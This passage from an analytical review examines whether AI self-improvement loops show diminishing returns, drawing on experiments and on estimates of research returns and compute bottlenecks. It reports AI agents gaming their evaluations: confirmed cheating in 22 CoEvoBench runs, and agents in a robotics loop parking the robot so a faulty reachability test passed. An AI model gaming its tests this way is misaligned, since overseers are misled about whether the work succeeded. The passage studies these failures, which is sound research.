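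Xiao and colleagues compared the finished systems with a reference system, which ran the maker's own instruction-following version of the same small model in a good harness. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting system and the reference each researcher closed, calculated from the average scores. The second target was MiniCPM5, a 2-billion-parameter model.

| Researcher | Gap closed, 9B target (%) | Gap closed, 2B target (%) |
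|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 31 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 23 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 19 | 33 |

In runs that improved on the starting system, the first candidate that a researcher tested typically produced about three quarters of the total gain. Xiao and colleagues traced 28 improving runs in which their audit found no cheating, and the first gain was the largest in 25 of them. Later successes were also rarer. Where a researcher tested five or more candidates, each one was less than half as likely to beat all earlier ones in the second half of the remaining work as in the first.

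Some of that fall is expected by chance alone. If ten equally promising candidates arrive in random order, the second has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far and the tenth only a one-in-ten chance. Xiao and colleagues accounted for this by shuffling the order of the candidates within each run. Early candidates set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, so the early progress was real, but later candidates did so no more often than they would have in random order.

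One reason is that the harness and the small model depend heavily on each other. In the longest run, GPT-6 Astra tested 16 candidates on the app tasks and improved quickly at first, but only two of the later candidates beat the best so far. Both times, it had revised the harness and then retrained the small model to suit it. Small models that the researchers had trained averaged 19.8% in the harness built for them and 2.6% in the reference harness, although the reference harness was better for the maker's own version of the model. An improvement to the harness could therefore undo the benefit of earlier training, and the researcher had to repeat that training.

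Weaker research agents also persisted with methods that weren't working. On the terminal tasks, Qwen3.8-max found that training had not helped, attributed this to a shortage of data, and trained again on a larger set. GPT-6 Astra abandoned training after one comparison showed that it lowered the score. The two runs had nearly the same final test scores, so on these tasks better judgement saved effort but did not produce a better system.

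Xiao and colleagues confirmed cheating in 22 of the 75 runs and scored those runs with the original model in place of the trained one. None of the 22 were GPT-6 Astra's, so its lead is partly due to not cheating. Scores during development were too high because the researchers used the same tasks to score many candidates and choose the best. In one of Astra's runs, the final system solved 42 of the 51 tasks used to choose it, but only 22 of 51 new ones.

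CoEvoBench is good evidence that iteration has diminishing returns, but it doesn't test what happens when the system making the improvements also gets better. GPT-6 Astra did the research and was no more capable after 24 hours than at the start. The small model it improved never took over the research. Both sides of the debate expect a fixed improver to run out of easy gains. The starting point also favoured a large first gain, because the small model initially scored about 1%. On the software tasks it couldn't follow the required format, so a harness that fixed this let the model use abilities it already had.

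### A second round with human feedback

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. Ten AI agents each had six days and 1,000 GPU-hours to turn a 30-billion-parameter model into a useful assistant. The best agent, again GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to the model maker's own assistant across 12 benchmarks. The agents then had three more days to improve their models using votes from people who had compared the models' answers.

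Whether returns diminished in the second stage depended on the measure. Benchmark scores barely changed, with a median gain of 2 points of the gap, but people's ratings relative to the maker's assistant rose for eight of the ten models, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. Changes in benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in ratings.

The second stage was also shorter and used a different kind of feedback, and the agents left more than two fifths of their remaining GPU-hours unused. A small gain under those conditions doesn't show that little further improvement was possible. As in CoEvoBench, the agents doing the training did not change.

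### Seven successive improvements in AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the best example of sustained gains, a system called AIDE² built at the company Weco AI. In its inner loop, a research agent writes and tests code for machine-learning and optimisation problems. In its outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent scores higher on data it never saw while working. Every version has the same dollar budget per task, so none can raise its score just by using more computing power.

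In its main run, which lasted eight days, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Improvements became less frequent after the first two but continued until late in the run. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in a second run and four in a third.

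Because the grades are noisy, the best grade so far tends to rise over 100 gradings even if none of the rewrites helps, so results on other tasks are better evidence. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. But the version from step 47 did better than the final version on two of the four, so the last two accepted rewrites didn't improve the agent on every benchmark.

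The outer loop used Weco's human-built agent, which stayed the same throughout. *What Improves, Who Drives It* therefore uses AIDE² as an example of how seven gains in a row do not show that the mechanism producing them had improved. The language models also stayed fixed, with Claude Opus 4.7 proposing the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash running the research agents.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran the missing comparison, which they call an ignition test. They compared the agent from step 47 with the human-built agent as the one running the outer loop. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same research agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent's runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps, and the human-built agent's after about 40. With three runs per agent, Srikanth and colleagues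 call the result inconclusive, and they say a decisive test would cost too much.

The tie still means that an automated process had produced an improver that did about as well as one that took people two years. But neither arm used the simple agent that AIDE² started with, so the test can't show how much the rewrites had changed the agent's skill as an improver. The original run and both arms also all ended near 0.78. Perhaps the selection tasks or the fixed language model left little room above that level, in which case even a much better improver would have ended near the same level.

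### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model examine and change its own weights. It could run code, test itself on practice problems and read its internal activity, but it couldn't use any training method. Most of its errors on maths problems came from answers that never ended. It was usually right when it did finish, so it looked for changes that would make it stop in time.

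In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 61.3% with the edit from session 2 and to 63.8% with the one from session 8. The paper reports that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the edits didn't build on one another. Each session began with the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Because the original model made every edit, the experiment doesn't test whether an improved model makes better edits.

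Fan and colleagues' results with smaller models from the same family bear more directly on the question. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits. The 4-billion model made changes that broke it in testing, then withdrew them, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the largest model tested its ideas and acted on the results.

Together with STOP and the differences between researchers in CoEvoBench, this is fairly strong evidence that more capable systems make better improvers. A recursive loop also requires self-improvement to produce the extra capability, but in all these comparisons the stronger models' advantage came from training by the companies that made them.

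### 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen

Later improvements can also fail to build on earlier ones for reasons that have little to do with the improver's ability. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents wrote and revised the software of a simulated household robot. The agents could also find and install outside models, for example to recognise objects. People could repair the testing system but not write any of the robot's skills. The main task, putting mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, takes about fifteen steps.

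The loop ran for 123 rounds over several weeks and had some early successes. The robot couldn't see the condiments from where it started. Once the testing system reported this correctly, the agents found a suitable planning model, fixed a bug in it and gave the robot a way to search. They kept producing changes that passed their tests, but the robot never completed the fridge task. In the last twenty rounds, it failed at the same points every time.

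One obstacle was the phrase "the top shelf", because the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify the top one. The agents wrote geometric rules to do this, but the code grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds and still failed when the view changed. A different type of model, which handles images and language together, picked out the correct shelf in all four images that Wang tried. The agents installed models of this type only after a person suggested it, and the robot's code never called them.

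A second obstacle was the length of the task. If each of fifteen steps works 80% of the time, the robot completes the task in 3.5% of attempts. Raising the tenth step's success rate to 90% increases this to 4.0%. The robot also reaches the tenth step in only 13% of attempts, so the agents get little information about how to improve it. Nearly all the accepted changes were therefore to perception, the first step. In round 118 the agents found a better way to grasp objects, which also worked in new scenes, but the robot failed every task in the remaining five rounds.

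The testing system also caused problems. For much of the run, it counted any object within a sphere around the robot's arm as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot so that the object lay exactly at the sphere's edge, where the robot passed the test but couldn't grasp anything. When Wang's system repeated comparisons in which the old and new versions had given different results, nearly half the differences disappeared. People made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for every change it accepted from the agents.

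Wang concludes that the agents rarely limited progress and that a stronger agent would mostly have written the wrong rules faster. The run partly supports this, since switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra partway through didn't solve the task, and raising Astra's reasoning effort made no visible difference. But this was one long run without a control group, and the first switch to Astra also lowered the reasoning effort.

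A stronger agent might have helped more if it had been free to repair the testing system. The agents diagnosed several of the system's faults, but only people could fix them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about loops with a fixed, faulty testing system than about recursive improvement in general. It does show that gains accumulate only if, in each round, the agent receives a correct account of the failure, can change whatever is causing it, and faces a test that can detect the improvement.

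### When part of the system stays fixed

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues turn the question of what an agent can change into a general criterion. They argue that self-revision runs into diminishing returns if the set of changes within its reach stays fixed, and can escape only if that set keeps growing. If quality starts at *V*₀ and can never exceed *B*, then:

sum of all future gains ≤ *B* − *V*₀

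If a score starts at 60 and can't pass 100, gains of at least one point can continue for no more than 40 rounds. A system that gained at least some fixed amount every round would eventually pass any ceiling, so if there is a ceiling, gains that continue forever have to shrink towards zero.

They then consider an agent with a frozen language model and an editable harness. Such an agent might write a script for testing parts of a program separately and reuse it in later rounds. It could then check, and therefore make, changes that it couldn't before. Rewriting the harness could therefore delay diminishing returns for a while, although the frozen model would eventually limit progress. The paper makes clear that both the delay and the limit are assumptions, but they fit the experiments above reasonably well. AIDE² and ELITE rewrote only the harness, so if their gains level off, we can't conclude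 that the same would happen to a system that can retrain its own language model.

The formal result is weaker than it may look. It applies to any score with a maximum, even that of a system that halves its errors every round forever. It doesn't establish how high that maximum is or how many rounds it takes to get close. A growing set of possible changes is necessary for escape but not sufficient, because the new changes may bring ever smaller gains.

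The paper also reports an experiment in which coding agents revised their answers to 55 software problems over four rounds. With the stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 in successive rounds. But the agent stopped working on each problem once it had solved it, so later rounds had fewer and harder problems. The agent also revised its answers rather than itself, so this is ordinary self-optimisation.

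Data from real work don't settle the cause either. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at one company, each set of changes was typically about 77% as large as the one before. In 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, the figure for human programmers was 86%. People and machines both seem to start with large changes and finish with small ones, whatever limits they face.

A system that picks the best answer from its agents can do no better than the best answer any agent can reach, so running more agents doesn't raise that limit. A majority vote could do better, but only if the agents fail on different problems. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that 30 agents based on two Claude models tended to fail together. Every round included at least one problem that all the agents failed, and most of the agents failed 23 of the 55 problems. Agents built on models from different companies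 might have more varied weaknesses, but the experiment didn't include any.

### The cost of checking each change

Returns can also diminish because smaller improvements take more testing to confirm. Suppose two agents each solve about 80% of tasks, and we test both on 60 tasks. Their scores will often differ by 7 points by chance, so the test can't reliably detect a true improvement of 5 points. Detecting it 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the agents are equally good, would take roughly 1,000 tasks per agent. An improvement of 2.5 points would take about 4,000. Giving both agents the same tasks lowers these numbers, but halving the improvement still roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. As improvements get smaller, a loop that relies on tests must therefore either run many more tasks for each change or accept more changes that don't help.

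Testing already accounts for most of the tokens that some systems use for self-improvement. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how many tokens agents use to improve themselves and how many they use to do their tasks. It covered two language models and two series of tasks, 105 in software repositories and 89 in a computer terminal. Three of the methods it studied, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, propose changes to the agent's skills or harness and test them on earlier tasks. All three used more tokens for self-improvement than for the tasks, and testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the self-improvement tokens. Between 24% and 53% of the self-improvement tokens went to versions that no later task used.

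Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a much simpler one, in which the agent updates a short note of lessons from its failures after every four tasks, without testing whether the note helps. The simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. On the terminal tasks with the DeepSeek model, an agent that learned nothing solved 69.7% of the tasks with 186 million tokens. The agent with notes solved 78.7% with 215 million, and Meta-Harness solved 77.5% with 763 million.

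Skipping tests altogether is risky, though. ELITE saves money by not testing its agents on tasks. It cost about $8 per run in the DeepSeek experiment, compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. But when Ren and colleagues also removed ELITE's basic checks that each new agent runs properly, its score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks fell to 59.4%, slightly below its starting score.

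The short series of tasks also put the more elaborate methods at a disadvantage, because an agent can build a better harness once and then use it indefinitely. In the terminal example, Meta-Harness spent 578 million tokens on improving itself and used about 30 million fewer than the note-taking agent on the 89 tasks. If it had stopped changing and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to save as many as it had spent on improving itself.

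## How quickly do software improvements become harder to find?

Experiments on self-improving agents last days or weeks, but people have been improving chess programs, image classifiers and language models for years. That record gives some idea of how fast the easy improvements run out. The quantity to estimate is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. On a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than one.

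### Dividing progress by effort

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if a program comes to need 1/64 as much computation for the same job while the team working on it grows 16-fold, efficiency has doubled six times and effort four times, so *r* is 6/4, or 1.5. Team size can stand in for cumulative effort because, when effort grows exponentially, its running total doubles just as often.

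With an *r* of 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which is more than enough to supply that research. If efficiency had doubled only three times, *r* would be 0.75. Each doubling would then take 2.5 times as much research as the last, and twice as many AI researchers would not be enough.

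Division can mislead when growth has not been steady for long. For example, if a team stays the same size but improves its program a little every year, its effort has grown by 0%, so division gives an infinite *r*, however hard the improvements have become to find. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) therefore fitted the full equation for research progress to detailed data where they could get them. Where they had only an average growth rate, they started with a very wide range of values for *r* and used the growth rate to work out which were more likely.

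### Research across the economy

The best-known estimates for other fields come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For the United States as a whole, they measured progress by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by about 1.4% a year and research effort by about 5.2%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 0.27, while the paper's own method gives about 0.32. At 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes nearly nine times as much research as the last.

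Ideas can get harder to find without *r* falling below one, though. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites Davidson's earlier estimates of *r*, about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for graphics chips, but warns that both may be somewhat too high. If *r* is 5, each halving of the cost of computing takes only 15% more research than the one before.

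The estimate for the whole economy is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data and got a similar *r* of 0.25, but they could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise together so closely that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent years would for separating the effect of extra researchers from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

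It is hard to measure how quickly software improvements become harder to find, partly because it is hard to decide whose work to count. Bloom and his co-authors had the same problem when they wanted to include the falling price of light, which depends on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They did not know how to add all of this research up.

### Estimates for five kinds of software

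The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted its rating gains since 2013 into equivalent increases in computing power, counting about 100 rating points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day to check proposed changes. Their fit to 255 data points gave an *r* of 0.83. Dividing the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in testing would have given 2.4. The choice of statistical method therefore determined whether the estimate for chess was well above the threshold or slightly below it.

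For four other fields, only an average rate of improvement was available, and effort was measured by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. The ranges in the table cover 90% of the probability, except the one for chess, which is an approximate 95% interval.

| Field | *r* by simple division | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
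| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above one, and it depends on a rough estimate of a two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues derived that estimate from another paper's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual rule that hardware doubles every two years.

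A single growth rate still narrows the plausible values of *r*. Before using it, the researchers allowed *r* to be anywhere from about 0.03 to 37. Afterwards, the top of each range was 3 to 13 times the bottom. But this narrowing assumes that the equation is right, which a single growth rate can't test.

### Forethought's estimate of 1 to 4

Eth and Davidson built on these figures, giving most weight to language models because automated AI researchers would probably be built from them. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. The price of running a model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Forethought estimates that training and running efficiency each double about every six months. In other areas of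 AI, doubling times ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for training image classifiers.

For *r*, Eth and Davidson rely on the estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision and on preliminary work suggesting that the value for language models was at least as high. They also make a rough calculation for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, which they tell readers to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

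They then make three adjustments:

- Better training combines with other gains, such as fine-tuning, better harnesses and faster ways of running a model. This could raise *r* by up to two times.
- Software research also gives models new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss. This could plausibly raise *r* by another two times.
- Computing power grew throughout the period and may deserve some of the credit. This lowers *r*.

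The two upward adjustments produce a best guess of about 1 to 4. The downward one reduces it to about 0.5 to 2 for a system on fixed hardware.

Most of that final range is above one, so Eth and Davidson think it at least fairly likely that feedback would outpace diminishing returns, though they aren't confident. They accept that *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit for a given set of chips. But they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since people differ widely in ability and evolution need not have produced the best possible mind. They add that *r* will have had less time to fall if AI takes over research soon.

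The adjustments are judgements, and they affect the answer as much as the data do. The upward adjustments could be too large. If the numerator includes gains from fine-tuning and harnesses, the denominator should include the people who produced those gains. If the number of those people grew faster than the number of other researchers, the upward correction would be smaller.

### Problems with the data

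A few discoveries may account for most of an average growth rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained and compared older and newer kinds of language model. The switch from LSTMs, which process text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which processes many words at once, accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale at 2023 computing levels. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If ten years of progress came mainly from two ideas, the average growth rate is a poor guide to how much work the next doubling will take.

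The chess engine Stockfish partly addresses this complaint, because it improved through a long series of recorded changes. But its progress jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, which makes the trend harder to fit, and chess engines are very different from language models.

The choice of which researchers to count can push estimates of *r* up or down. Counting only language researchers leaves out contributors from other fields, such as the computer vision researchers who invented the shortcuts between layers that the Transformer uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, as the eight-month doubling time roughly implies, *r* would be about 1.2. If the relevant community includes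 universities and grew by only 50% a year, the same efficiency growth would give an *r* of about 2.4.

The narrower count is defensible because ideas from outside the leading companies may not work at the scale of the largest models. But staff numbers include people who do no research, and they give the newest recruit the same weight as the most experienced scientist. If companies had to hire less productive people as they grew, research effort rose more slowly than headcount, and the true *r* is higher than an estimate based on headcount.

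Growth in computing power has the opposite effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. Researchers who can run more and larger experiments should find more improvements, so dividing improvements by headcount alone attributes to researchers some gains that came from computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues correct for this by averaging the growth rates of research staff and research computing, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Suppose that in one year staff doubles once, computing for experiments doubles twice, and a company spends equally on both. Effort has doubled 1.5 times. If efficiency also doubled 1.5 times, *r* is 1, whereas using headcount alone would give 1.5. The correction needs spending data that companies rarely publish. It also applies only to past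 growth, and doesn't show whether software could keep improving if computing stopped growing.

A different objection is that most estimates of *r* measure the numerator as a fall in the training compute needed for a given ability, and some advances are hard to express that way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also counts algorithmic progress as a rise in ability from a given amount of compute. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations, and there is no obvious figure for how much more efficient that made it. Forethought raises *r* to account for such advances, assuming that better abilities are worth some amount of extra efficiency.

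### Newer estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1 in September 2026. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort, counting both people and computing, triples too. But they also list other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown, which run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Keeping their figure for effort, these would imply very different values of *r*:

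| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Initial training, models of all sizes | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All software improvements, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All software improvements, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The tenfold estimate dates from February 2026, so newer and broader measures tend to give a higher *r*. Progress may have sped up, or older measures may have left out much of it. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the historical figures suggest. That would lower *r* for any given rate of progress.

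Tadepalli reached almost the same central value in October 2026 by a different method, measuring effort by headcount at leading companies and efficiency by an average of four sources. The slowest of these implied a gain of about 9% a year, because it counted only improvements that help models of every size equally. The fastest implied a 3.2-fold gain. The resulting *r* was 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

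Tadepalli also treats ability separately instead of converting it into efficiency. Ability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing does on those tasks. In this model, progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above one. Improving efficiency alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that only people can do, and improving ability alone would spread a fixed set of computers over more and more tasks.

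The returns on ability range from 0.60 to 8.22, with a central estimate of 3.45. The central estimate is above one, but it can't compensate for a return on efficiency below one, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. If the model is right, Forethought's adjustment for new abilities is partly a mistake. It is only partly one because Forethought counts doing an already automated task better as a gain in ability, whereas Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency.

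Both returns were above one in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and some come from different periods. The simulations are more useful for showing which measurement matters most. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove about 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

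The 2026 figures lower the central value to about one, the bottom of Forethought's range of 1 to 4. This is weak evidence that improvements have become harder to find since 2025, because much of the difference comes from leaving out the upward adjustments and from measuring effort by the rapid growth of company staff. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, which measures effort by the number of published papers, is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. A central value between one and two is therefore reasonable, and all of these ranges except Ho and Whitfill's include values on both sides of the threshold.

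### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates come from research done mainly by people. Applying them to AI researchers means assuming that AI adds to research effort in the same way as extra staff. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption to get a usable number, but say that nobody understands well how AI and extra staff differ.

Most of the estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can deploy depends on how efficiently it runs models. Tadepalli's 3.2-fold figure measures running costs, after removing the effect of better hardware. Used alone, it would give an *r* of about 1.4. But it comes from the prices of a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and its margin of error alone would allow an *r* anywhere from 0.5 to 2.2.

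The standard equation also assumes that enough extra researchers can make up for a lack of better ones. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation likewise treats enough copies of a weak AI as equal to a strong one. A company that doubles its staff also gains people with different training and ideas, whereas copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, as with the 30 coding agents that kept failing on the same problems. Extra copies would then duplicate more work than extra people do, and *r* would be lower.

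Rising intelligence could have the opposite effect. A new generation of AI researchers might be better at choosing experiments as well as cheaper to run, and one excellent choice can save months of work. The historical data can't show how much this would help, because human researchers did not become much more intelligent as their numbers grew. Tadepalli's model also leaves out most of this possibility, because it counts an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task.

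The speed at which research labour grows also matters. Staff numbers at the leading companies have roughly doubled or tripled each year, but automation could multiply research labour far more in a short time. Suppose doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example. A millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, would then make progress more than 3,000 times as fast and fit a year's work into less than three hours. No laboratory could do this while single experiments take days and some discoveries have to wait for others. Beyond some point, extra researchers must therefore add less than they did before, and an *r* measured while teams were doubling would be too high for so large an increase.

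## Can software keep improving without more computing power?

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Self-improving software can provide more and better researchers, but not more chips. A fixed stock of chips need not hold progress back if clever researchers can manage without extra experiments. Otherwise, much of the extra research labour will be wasted, and an *r* (returns to software research) measured while companies were buying more chips every year will be too high.

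### Ten times the researchers, the same experiments

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and multiplies its research labour by ten. If every improvement takes one experiment and a fixed amount of thought, the laboratory finds no more improvements than before, and nine tenths of its labour is idle. Labour and experiments are then perfect complements. If researchers can instead use reasoning to predict results they would otherwise have tested, labour can substitute for experiments, and progress speeds up a lot.

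Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. The usual formula, with equal weights, is:

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

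Here ρ (rho) is 1 − (1/elasticity). The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and the number of experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

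The bottom four rows differ by less than a factor of two when labour grows tenfold, but by a factor of nearly 70 when it grows a thousandfold, so these cases are hard to tell apart until labour has grown a great deal.

Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses such ceilings in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between 2 and about 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and one below 30 doubtful, which would put the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. A commenter pointed out that the ceilings also depend on the assumption that laboratories are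 now evenly balanced between labour and compute. Such a balance would be quite a coincidence, since the compute available for experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years and labour far less.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought in various years between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

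A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, so the same chips can carry out fewer experiments as those runs grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

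The two versions give opposite results because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a unit of compute halves, but the largest training run needs eight times as many units. An experiment of that size then costs four times as much. If a company now spends a larger share of its budget on compute, it is switching to something that has become cheaper under the first version, but paying more for something it can't do without under the second.

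Adding the size of the largest runs to the calculation reversed the result, when it should have made little difference if the first version were complete. But the second version uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If the assumed ratio was off by the same proportion every year, the error would cancel out, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

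Most of the paper's checks gave similar results, but one that calculated compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold. The data therefore don't settle whether compute and labour are substitutes. This matters because, in the paper's model, if the elasticity is below one and the stock of chips is fixed, growth can become explosive only if a fixed team of human researchers could already have made it so, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

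A fixed stock of chips can slow progress even without a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider an elasticity of exactly one. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so a 1% increase in labour alone raises research effort by only a third of 1%. This divides *r* by three, which lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, so progress slows.

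### Gains that grew with the size of training runs

More chips may also have produced some of the progress that people credit to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level, which takes more compute. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the trend implies that switching from LSTMs to an early kind of Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

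Other changes, such as different ways of normalising the signals inside a network, helped about equally at every size, most by less than a factor of two. The paper estimates total algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100-fold for small training runs and about 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. Two changes whose benefits depend on size account for 88% of the larger figure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

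Suppose a new algorithm is 10 times as efficient as the old one at this year's training budgets and would be 100 times as efficient at the budgets expected in five years. If budgets grow that much, measured efficiency will rise another tenfold without any new discoveries. If they stop growing, the second tenfold gain has to come from new ideas. An *r* estimated while budgets were growing would then overstate what software research can do on fixed chips.

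The size of this effect is uncertain. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the 2023 figures are based on a very long extrapolation. The figures also depend on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. The experiments leave out improvements in data and everything invented after 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggest that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because their budgets were growing. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of those chips, as universities already do to some extent. This reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found.

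### Smaller experiments

Researchers could get around a shortage of chips by running experiments on smaller models. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the model, a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the computing power to train. But many researchers have come to distrust results from very small models, because those results often fail to hold at larger sizes.

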